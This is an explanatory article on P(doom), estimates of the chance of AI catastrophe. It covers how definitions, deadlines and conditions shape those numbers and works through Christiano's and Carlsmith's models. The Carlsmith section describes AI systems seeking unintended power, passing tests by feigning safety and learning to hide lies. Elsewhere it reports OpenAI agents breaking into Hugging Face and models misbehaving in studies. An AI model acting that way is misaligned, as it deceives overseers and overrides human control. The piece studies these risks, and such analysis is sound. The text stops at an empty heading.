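# P(doom): estimating the chance of AI catastrophe, and weighing it with the chance of a good outcome

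## What P(doom) is and where the term came from

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, used the term among themselves for years, partly as a dark joke. It reached the general public in September 2026, and a month later Harford (2026) called it "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

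### A probability for something that happens at most once

A P(doom) is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects doom, given what they know. An insurer can set premiums by counting how many houses in a district burned down last year, but nobody can count past extinctions of humanity by AI. The online explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that a person who gives 20% does not mean that doom has followed in a fifth of some set of earlier cases.

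People use numbers of this kind in ordinary life. Suppose a woman selling her flat has accepted an offer and puts the chance that the buyer pulls out at 20%. The sale is a one-off event, but her 20% still has a definite meaning. She would be equally happy with a prize if the buyer withdraws or the same prize if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 20 of which are red. If she would rather bet on the buyer withdrawing, her real probability is above 20%. She may go up to 40% when his surveyor finds damp in the kitchen. A neighbour who knows that he has already pulled out of two purchases may have been at 60% all along. The two can disagree without either having reasoned badly, because they know different things.

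The outcome of the sale can't show whether 20% was a good estimate. Even if the buyer withdraws, she expected that to happen one time in five. We can only check a long run of forecasts. If an estate agent gives a 20% chance of withdrawal to each of a hundred sales, about twenty buyers should withdraw. Human extinction offers no long run, and nobody could collect on the bet either, so the bag of balls only defines what the number means. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters, proposed replacing vague forecasts with ones tied to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford remarks that waiting is not very satisfactory when the forecast is that everyone will die.

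A P(doom) of 60% means a 60% chance of catastrophe, and someone can hold that estimate while believing that better decisions would lower it to 10%. The word "doom" can obscure this because it suggests that the outcome is fated.

### Extinction, takeover and existential catastrophe

People use "doom" for several different events. Extinction means that every human dies. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, and humans may or may not survive. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any future in which people live on but have permanently lost most of what they could have achieved. That concept goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The essay *Disambiguating Doom* quotes his definition of an existential risk, one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".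 The essay also lists "gigadeath", the death of billions. A pandemic that killed four billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be gigadeath, but not extinction, and probably not an existential catastrophe.

Extinction and AI takeover can each happen without the other. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two broad routes to disaster, one where people turn very powerful AI into a weapon and one where they lose control of it. In the first, a small group could use AI to design a pathogen that kills everybody, causing extinction without a takeover. In the second, AI systems could end up running the world and leave humans alive, even comfortable, but with no say in anything. Whether that counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what one thinks humanity's potential consists of, so two people who expect the same future could disagree about it.

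For this reason, *taboo p doom*, a short post on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place, recommends separate probabilities for extinction and disempowerment. Preventing each plausibly requires different measures, and a sensible starting estimate for one may be quite wrong for the other. A reader replied that Bostrom's definition had already combined the two.

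A person's P(doom) can depend heavily on how they define doom. In a debate from autumn 2026, Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI news, put his P(doom) by 2050 at "literally zero". According to his opponent Shapira, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he also gave a 5% chance that a silicon substrate will have replaced every human body by that year. Someone else could easily count that 5% as doom.

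### From a sceptic's aside to a common shorthand

The earliest known use of the term was sceptical. On 25 May 2009, a programmer named Tim Tyler, commenting on the LessWrong post *This Failing Earth*, wondered why "p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated". He meant the end of the world from any cause. He argued that people had wrongly predicted it for thousands of years, partly because doing so brought them attention. His example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who drew notice by giving a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. Tyler used the term again in 2010, this time about AI, when he warned that an organisation that wants donations to save the world is a poor place to ask for p(DOOM).

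People discussed this probability before it had a name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and did more than anyone to spread concern about AI, wrote in an early online exchange that the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity were "easily larger than 10%". He used the estimate to decide what to work on, adding that if somebody could show the chance was below 1%, he would drop the subject and turn to more realistic dangers.

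After Tyler, the term does not turn up again for about ten years, until the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in late 2021 in one of a series of written dialogues with people at MIRI. It is unclear whether he got it from Tyler, made it up himself or picked it up in conversation. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, which relies on a New York Times article for the 2009 origin, tentatively credits Yudkowsky with making the term popular.

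The term spread widely in 2023. In March, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-4. That spring Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind such models who later won a Nobel Prize, resigned from Google and began to warn publicly about the technology. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, also began to issue public warnings. Hundreds of researchers, along with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Journalists started asking people for their P(doom), and by December the New York Times was describing it as Silicon Valley's grim new metric.

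### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints long stretches of his thread, and there is no percentage in them. The thread had more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

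The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, a colleague who agreed with Coxon and stayed at the company. He leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the attempt to make AI systems do what their builders intend. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* includes his exact words and his admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. In a follow-up post, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, supported the warning but described the danger more broadly, as human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes".

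The warning came when people were already worried about AI. In July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support efforts to pace the technology. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said she was shocked, but also that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the two companies' stock-market listings. Coxon had already denied that it was a marketing stunt. Klainerman, a mathematician who doubts that AI can sustain its own improvement, considers it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone.

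Some news coverage changed the figure, its source or its deadline. L'Express attributed the 10% to Coxon, as did the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, although the article itself names Hubinger. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then changes his deadline to 2030. A summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* has "this decade" where the text has "the next decade". Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* changed "more than 10%" to "under 10%".

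Most of these slips probably have one cause, which is that Coxon and Hubinger both used the word "decade", one for a period that ends around 2030 and the other for a period that ends in 2036. The difference is not small. If one spreads a 10% risk evenly over ten years, only a little over 4% of it falls before the end of 2030. (Hubinger did not say that he would spread it evenly.)

### Public estimates from zero to 99.99%

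Hubinger's figure is towards the low end of those that prominent people have given. The table lists ten of these figures and marks any from before October 2025 as "old", because AI has changed a great deal since then and the speakers may have changed their minds.

| Speaker | Estimate | Date | Event the number covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash Narayanan, AI commentator | 0% | Autumn 2026 | Doom by 2050, in his debate with Shapira |
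| Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta | Below 0.01% | April 2024 (old) | AI wiping out humanity, which he called less likely than an asteroid doing so |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | September 2026 | AI killing all humans within the next decade, as quoted by CBS News |
| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | 10–20% | June 2024 (old) | AI catastrophe, after he had allowed for other people's opinions |
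| Yoshua Bengio, Mila institute | About 20% | July 2023 (old) | AI turning out "catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 (old) | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Scott Aaronson, University of Texas | 5–50% | October 2026 | Humanity dooming itself with AI among the causes; the range reflects different definitions |
| Paul Christiano, later at the US AI Safety Institute | About 50% | April 2023 (old) | Humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI; he gave extinction a separate, lower figure |
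| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute | 50% | October 2026 | Doom, if anyone builds superintelligence |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Undated; repeated by Axios in September 2026 | AI catastrophe, with no period given |

The rows measure different things. Only Hubinger's gives both a precise event and a period. Irving's 50% is conditional on superintelligence being built, so his unconditional figure would be lower if he thinks it may never be. Christiano's number includes futures in which everyone survives. Averaging the column would therefore be a mistake, as would concluding that Christiano was five times as worried as Hubinger about the same event.

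These ten people are not a representative sample. They are well known and were willing to name a number, and reporters repeat the striking numbers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers in general, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%.

Even so, differences of definition cannot explain a range that runs from zero to near certainty. Some of these people must be badly wrong about the world, and it is hard to tell from the numbers which. Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. Shendruk objects that a percentage sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim without data behind it. How much to trust an estimate depends on how the forecaster made it and on whether people who forecast that way have been right about other things.

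P(doom) doesn't measure how good the future would be if there were no catastrophe. Irving's 50% implies another 50% in which superintelligence arrives and no catastrophe follows. That half might consist mostly of worlds not much better than the present one, or mostly of worlds in which people live far longer and better than anyone does now. P(doom) is the same in both cases, but a person deciding whether to speed AI up, slow it down or stop it would want to know which.

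## Saying which outcome, period and conditions the number covers

Two people can both give a P(doom) of 20% and mean very different events. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of the term's meanings: the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, the chance that we die soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can), and the chance that we die soon after someone builds superintelligence. King thinks there are about ten more. These probabilities depend on different facts. Anyone who expects AI to kill us within ten years must believe that AI can quickly become far more capable than today's language models. If we assume that superintelligence exists, the speed of progress no longer matters, and the question is how hard superintelligence is to align.

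King would drop the term "p(doom)", partly because giving a high number has become a way to signal membership among people who worry about AI. The LessWrong post *In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that people mean different things by the term but argues that even a rough answer is informative. Its author would explain the basic arguments to an AI company employee who answers "less than 1%", but would go straight to discussing what the employee should do if the answer is "80%". A rough answer does seem enough to tell 1% from 80%, but it doesn't help compare 10% with 30%, because the whole difference could come from the definition. To compare those, we need to know which outcome each number covers, over what period, and under what conditions.

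### The outcome

A reader of King's post made up a conversation to show how people can misunderstand each other when they define "doom" differently. Alice says that her P(doom) is 90%, meaning that AI will probably take power away from humans. Bob puts the chance of that at 95%, but he takes "doom" to mean that everyone dies, so he answers 5% and adds that AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge. They actually disagree about whether AI is worth losing control for, but they never discuss it.

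People differ even on what counts as extinction, which looks like the easiest outcome to define. If AI killed 99.999% of eight billion people, 80,000 would be left. Someone who expected that and took extinction literally could give a P(doom) of nearly zero. Asking about the death of most humans instead avoids this problem, but then a war that kills five billion people counts even if the survivors rebuild everything within a century.

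An estimate of extinction risk should also make clear whether it covers the end of humans alone or the end of humans and any successors. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will certainly go extinct at some point, if only because the universe will eventually run down, so the disaster must be extinction that comes too early. She adds that it need not be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species, or if AI takes our place, as long as the successors are intelligent and can feel and live well. Her best definition along these lines is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Narayanan, who put the chance of doom at zero and the chance that silicon replaces every human body at 5%, could appeal to a definition like this one. Most people who ask about extinction probably mean the death of actual humans.

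Counting only extinction also leaves out futures that many people consider about as bad. One of Greaves's examples is a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never recovers advanced technology. Another is an oppressive world government that technology makes permanent. Bostrom's definition covers these futures, but only because it refers to humanity's "potential", which is hard to define.

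Greaves tests possible meanings of humanity's "potential" on a case called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humans die out, with about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. If our potential is the best future that is still possible, the regime hasn't reduced it at all, because the escape is still possible. On that reading, almost nothing could count as an existential catastrophe, since some extremely unlikely accident could always put things right. On another reading, our potential is how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could from now on. But permanent dictatorships worry people because nobody expects humanity to act that way, so this reading leaves out the reason for the worry.

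She concludes that a workable notion of potential amounts to expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100, while extinction and permanent dictatorship are both worth 0. If the takeover cut the chance of a free future from 80% to 1%, the expected value fell from 80 to 1. The takeover was therefore an existential catastrophe, because it destroyed almost all of the expected value, even though a free future was still possible.

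This handles the dictatorship well, but it makes the definition depend on a threshold and on a person's values. The loss has to be a "large fraction" of the expected value, which Greaves says could mean 90% or, just as reasonably, 50%. Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance of AI systems taking over and keeping humans comfortable but powerless. If one thinks such a life is worth 70 out of 100 and the other thinks it is worth 5, then at either threshold only the second will count the takeover as an existential catastrophe, and their P(doom)s will be 20 points apart.

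The word "permanent" also causes problems. A comment on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* imagines a tyrant who rules for a thousand years, after which humanity gets another chance and almost certainly ends up with a wonderful future. The commenter wouldn't count this as an irreversible disaster. A thousand bad years are a small part of the total if humanity lasts for millions, but anyone born under the tyrant would surely call it doom.

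Humans could also lose their influence slowly, without anyone seizing power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) relays an argument about how this might happen. Governments and companies currently need people's work and consent, so people can put pressure on them by striking, boycotting or voting. If AI does the work instead, those checks may weaken. It would be very hard to say in which year this became a catastrophe.

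All this supports the advice in *taboo p doom* to estimate extinction and disempowerment separately. People can still use "existential catastrophe" as a total, but they should list what it includes and say whether AI has to be the cause. Another reader of King's post asked where disasters without AI belong, and King agreed that someone might report a high P(doom) because of bioterrorism and leave others thinking the worry was AI.

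### The period

Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses P(doom) for the chance that AI ever kills us. One person could consistently give 10% for the next ten years and 40% for all time. The number for the longer period can't be lower, because that period includes the shorter one.

Some forecasters measure the period from an event instead of a date. They might ask how likely a catastrophe is within ten years of the first AI that can do all human work. If that AI arrives in 2045, the period ends in 2055. This lets people who disagree about how soon powerful AI will come compare their views on how dangerous it will be. But to estimate the chance of catastrophe by a particular year, we also need a forecast of when the AI will arrive.

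A forecast also needs to specify which event has to happen before the deadline. If AI systems gained lasting control in 2034 and killed everyone in 2038, that would be a takeover by 2035 but not an extinction by 2035, although by then nobody could have prevented the deaths. The timing can be even less clear with dictatorships. In another of Greaves's cases, "Secret lock-in", a regime has technology that makes it impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else goes on hoping. She thinks the catastrophe happens when the regime takes over, not when people learn the truth. A forecast of permanent dictatorship by 2035 should therefore cover any regime that takes power by 2035 and turns out to be permanent, even if nobody can confirm this until much later.

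A short period can also rule out some kinds of outcome. Someone estimating the risk over the next five or ten years will probably leave out the slow loss of human influence, which could take several decades.

### The conditions

Irving's 50% in the table above is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. To make a figure like this unconditional, we multiply it by the chance that superintelligence gets built and add any risk from weaker AI. If that chance is 60% by 2100, and we ignore weaker AI, then 50% becomes 30%. Someone who agrees with Irving about what superintelligence would do, but thinks there is only a 4% chance of anyone building it by then, would get 2% and look like an optimist.

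The other large assumption is how governments and AI companies will behave. In a November 2025 episode of the podcast Doom Debates, *AI Corrigibility Debate*, MIRI researcher Max Harms put the chance of doom between 80% and 95%. He stressed that this was "conditional on charging forth", meaning that companies carry on much as they are now. Shapira, who hosts the podcast, said that his own estimate was only 50% because it already combined the scenarios with and without a pause.

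Shapira might agree with Harms about everything except the chance of a pause. Suppose Shapira puts the probability of doom at 85% if companies charge ahead and 15% if they pause, and considers the two equally likely. His overall estimate would then be 50%. Harms could accept both conditional figures and still give his own answer, since he was only talking about the case where companies charge ahead.

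*In partial defence of p(doom)* gives an unconditional estimate of about 80%, which depends even more on politics. The other 20% comes mostly from the chance that the US government stops everyone in the world from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. If the chance of such a policy accounts for 15 of the 20 points, and the policy would remove the danger completely, then the chance of doom without it is 80 out of 85, or 94%.

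### Christiano's separate answers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said on a podcast in 2023 that he saw perhaps a 10–20% chance that AI would take over and many or most people would die. Al-Sibai's headline, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, used the top of that range. That April, Christiano published *My views on doom* (2023), a short post he wrote largely because people had misread numbers he had quoted on a podcast. In it, he answers several questions separately and uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

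| Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build later does | 7% |
| **AI takeover in total** | **22%** |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die in that time for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, in total** | **20%** |
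| Humanity ruins its future in some other way during rapid change, for example through a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or driving itself crazy | 15% |
| **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI, in total** | **46%** |

Christiano's 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover and 15% for other bad outcomes. He doesn't add the 11% for mass death in a takeover because the 22% already includes it. Most humans die in 20 of the 46 percentage points, so most survive in the other 26. He thinks most people could survive a takeover because the AI systems might care about humans at least a little. He could honestly have given 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% as his P(doom), depending on which outcome he took the term to mean.

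His categories are imprecise in places. He explained in the comments that "most humans" meant more than half, and admitted that he had treated mass death from war or terrorism as nearly the same as extinction. He also warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously, writing that they have about half a significant figure and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. Only the 15% had much to do with his work, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

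In the comments under the post, Christiano and a reader tried to work out how much the chance of disaster depends on efforts to prevent it. The reader put the chance that things go badly at 95% or more if governance is absent or mostly fails. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% in the world he expected. If nobody ever tried, he thought the chance of takeover might reach 80–90% in the long run.

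The reader replied that they had meant a different condition, that whatever people try turns out to be insufficient. This is a bad condition for a forecast because the best evidence that the efforts were insufficient would be the catastrophe itself, so a number close to 100% is unsurprising. Christiano also had doubts about his own condition, because a company that wants to sell a reliable product will do some safety work anyway, and it is unclear whether that counts as an effort to avoid takeover. A condition works best when an observer could check whether it held without knowing the outcome, for example "no country requires a licence to train the largest models".

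### One set of beliefs, four numbers

Suppose that Marta, an imaginary forecaster, thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2035 and a 90% chance that someone does by 2100. If it is built, she gives it a 20% chance of taking over, and she thinks half of all takeovers would kill everyone. She adds another 15 percentage points for other permanent disasters, in which people survive. For simplicity, suppose also that a catastrophe can happen only immediately after superintelligence is built.

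| What someone asks Marta | Calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2035? | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 5% |
| Will AI cause human extinction if someone builds superintelligence? | 0.2 × 0.5 | 10% |
| Will AI take over by 2100? | 0.9 × 0.2 | 18% |
| Will there be any existential catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence? | 0.2 + 0.15 | 35% |

People use "P(doom)" for all four of these, and the highest is seven times the lowest. If Marta reads some disappointing news about AI research and lowers her chance of superintelligence by 2035 from 50% to 20%, her chance of extinction by 2035 drops from 5% to 2%. Her 10% and 35% stay the same, because she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Someone who heard only the extinction figure for 2035 might think she had become less worried about that danger.

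### Whether one number hides people's choices

Harms has a deeper objection to P(doom) than its vagueness: he told Shapira that humanity is in control of its fate, and that he doesn't think probability is the right tool for describing a situation in which we have power. The woman selling her flat could sensibly say there was a 20% chance that the buyer would pull out. It would be odd for her to say there was a 20% chance that she would pull out herself, because that is her decision. In the same way, a single figure for doom can make the future sound like something that will just happen to us, when much of it depends on what people choose to do.

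Low numbers can mislead in this way as much as high ones. A minister might put the risk at 5% because she is sure that her government will regulate AI strictly. A colleague who hears "5%" may then conclude that there is little to worry about and vote against the regulation. Her forecast was reasonable when she made it, but announcing it helped make it wrong. Similarly, if a government keeps predicting that its rivals will never slow down, the rivals may conclude that it doesn't plan to slow down either.

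The usual reply is that a forecast can take choices into account. A doctor who gives a patient an 80% chance of recovery is assuming that he will take his medicine, not that his choices don't matter. Christiano said that his figures already allowed for people doing their best to prevent disaster. Nearly everyone's individual choices also make hardly any difference to the total. A private citizen who campaigned for AI safety every weekend would probably not change the chance of doom by a hundredth of a percentage point, so she can largely ignore her own choices when estimating it.

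This reply shows that an unconditional P(doom) makes sense, but it works much less well for people with power. The president of the United States or the head of a large AI company could change the number a great deal, and so could millions of voters together. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* wrote that our collective response could dramatically raise or lower the risk. People in a position to act need at least two numbers, one for if they act and one for if they don't.

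Marta's 20% for takeover could be an average of this kind. Perhaps she thinks the risk is 30% if developers can build superintelligence without a licence and 10% if governments require one, and considers the two cases equally likely. A legislator deciding how to vote on licences learns very little from the 20%. He needs to know that Marta thinks licences would cut the risk by 20 percentage points.

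### An expert study with and without mitigation

Saeri and colleagues asked experts for pairs of estimates like these in a Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants, from 37 countries, considered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

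| Kind of risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Racing between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

For these risks, the experts thought fairly ordinary precautions would remove between two fifths and three fifths of the danger. An expert who gave only one figure for misaligned AI could have said 17% or 9%, depending on whether they assumed those precautions were taken. Even with precautions, however, none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

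These are probabilities of a catastrophe, which the study defined as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. That threshold is far lower than extinction. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The tournaments also had different participants, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap between their estimates and these. Adding up the rows would be a mistake because one disaster could belong to several kinds of risk.

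The effect of mitigation is also less certain than it looks in the table. Saeri and colleagues described mitigation in a single sentence because they worried that details would sway the answers, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. One participant might have pictured a few voluntary tests and another an international treaty. The larger risks also had more room to fall, so a big drop doesn't prove that the experts thought a risk was easy to reduce.

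A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by putting the missing details into the sentence that contains the number:

> "I put a [number]% chance on [event, including what has to cause it] by [date], given [that someone builds superintelligence by then, or no assumption about this], and assuming that governments and developers [what they do]."

Marta could fill it in like this: "I put a 15% chance on AI systems killing every human by 2100, given that someone builds superintelligence by then and no government makes developers get a licence first."

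## Building an estimate by multiplying steps

Marta got her 5% for extinction by 2035 by multiplying 50%, 20% and 50%. Forecasters who want to show their reasoning often build a P(doom) like this. They list the steps that must all happen before the catastrophe can, give each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is:

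P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Counting possible futures shows why multiplying works. Out of 1,000 futures, Marta expects 500 to contain superintelligence by 2035. She expects it to take over in 100 of those 500, and everyone to die in 50 of those 100, which is 5% of the original 1,000. Her 20% for a takeover applies only to the 500 futures with superintelligence, so anyone checking it has to picture those futures rather than the average one.

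Small differences in the probability of each step make a large difference to the final estimate. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, while six at 90% each give 53%, about twice as much. Most people would call both 80% and 90% "very likely" and would struggle to say which they meant.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six steps to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. The report covers only one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant to give them and humanity permanently loses control.

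He worries about AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They understand the world well enough to see what power over people would get them. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
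|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
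| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for step 1 is Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, which draws on his colleagues' research and on expert opinion. He doesn't defend it in the report, and he invites readers to put in their own number.

He gives step 2 a probability of 80% because planning and an understanding of the world would help with many of the jobs people want AI to do. The remaining 20% is mostly for the possibility that they help less than we think. Perhaps collections of specialised systems could do the same work without any of them making its own plans.

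Step 3 compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks. Developers train a system by selecting for good behaviour, but they don't directly control or understand the objectives it ends up with. Power is useful for many different objectives, so a system whose objectives are slightly wrong may have a reason to seek it. Carlsmith still puts the probability of this step below 50%, because training strongly against any visible power-seeking might work quite well, and ordinary testing should catch many problems before release. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but only if it cared about what happened after its release and nobody noticed the pretence.

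If dangerous systems look attractive, some careless company or government will probably use one, so he puts step 4 at 65%. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expects smaller accidents to come first, and one reason step 4 might not happen is that people heed those warnings.

Step 5 requires far more than a disaster that does a trillion dollars of damage. After such a disaster, governments could ban whole classes of AI, and power-seeking systems would face defences that people had built with the help of other AI systems. But Carlsmith points out that being warned of a problem doesn't solve it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and climate change is still getting worse. Developers who punish an AI for lying may also teach it to tell only the lies they can't detect.

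He says he thought least about step 6. He leaves a 5% chance that a future run by the AI systems would turn out to be good.

The product is about 5%, and he would have added a percentage point or two for similar disasters that don't fit all six steps. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the individual steps. Even certainty about step 1 would only have raised the product from 5.1% to 7.9%, so he had probably become more worried about at least one of the later steps. Raising steps 3 and 5 from 40% to 57% each would have been enough to take him past 10%.

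Someone who thinks recent AI progress has made Carlsmith's 65% out of date can redo the calculation with 95% and keep his other numbers, which gives 7.5%. Anyone who uses his framework and ends up at 50% must disagree with him about what happens after people can build these systems.

### How one forecaster reached 2.76%

In June 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum published a much more informal estimate, which put the chance that AI dooms humanity by 2040 at 2.76%. The writer had just debated Shapira, who lists 11 claims that contradict the case for doom and holds that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. The writer gave nine of the claims a probability.

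| Claim | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds AGI by 2040 | 15% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| AI can't threaten us physically | 1% |
| Greater intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% |
| Humans would spot a misaligned AGI and stop it | 20% |
| The most powerful AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% |
| Researchers can find a way to align superintelligence | 20% |
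| Aligned superintelligence leads to a utopian future | 80% |
| Misaligned superintelligence spares us | 1% |

The other two claims didn't affect the calculation. The claim that AI will improve at a manageable pace seemed to the writer to repeat the one about stopping a misaligned AGI. The writer thought the claim that predicting doom is bad reasoning counted equally against very high and very low estimates.

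These claims branch instead of forming a single chain like Carlsmith's. For example, if researchers succeed in aligning superintelligence, the outcome depends on what people do with it, but if they fail, it depends on whether the superintelligence spares us. The writer followed the branches through a flowchart and got 30.63%. The claim that lowered the result most was a 50% chance that the most powerful AI won't try to conquer the universe. Most of that 50% came from a 40% chance that AGI will share human interests without any special effort. A year earlier the writer would have said 60%, but had become more pessimistic after research from Anthropic and OpenAI showed current models misbehaving.

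So the steps alone gave a P(doom) of almost a third. The writer then multiplied it by three more numbers:

- 0.75, because people have often predicted the end of humanity and have always been wrong
- 0.2, because superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, had given an average of 0.12% in one study
- 0.6, because AI developers and governments aren't behaving as if they expect to die

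Together these adjustments cut the estimate to about one eleventh, from 30.63% to 2.76%. The adjustment for the superforecasters alone divides it by five. Without that adjustment the estimate would have been 13.8%, so the final number depends more on how far the writer trusts the superforecasters than on any belief about AI.

The arithmetic is also wrong. The writer calls the three numbers Bayes factors, which measure how much more or less likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes factors should multiply the odds, but the writer uses them to multiply the probability. A probability of 30.63% equals odds of 0.44 to 1. Multiplying those odds by all three factors gives 0.04 to 1, or a probability of 3.8%.

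The difference is small here, but it is much larger for people who start with a high estimate. Someone who started at 90% would end up at 8% by the writer's method and at 45% by the correct one. One commenter noticed that with these three factors the result could never be above 9%, whatever came out of the flowchart, but that limit exists only because of the mistake.

The three pieces of evidence also overlap. The superforecasters presumably knew about the failed predictions of doom and could see that AI developers weren't panicking. If that was partly why they gave such low numbers, the writer counted the same evidence twice. If their opinion already took into account everything in the other two factors, only their factor of 0.2 should apply, and the answer would be 8.1%.

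### Four ways to survive

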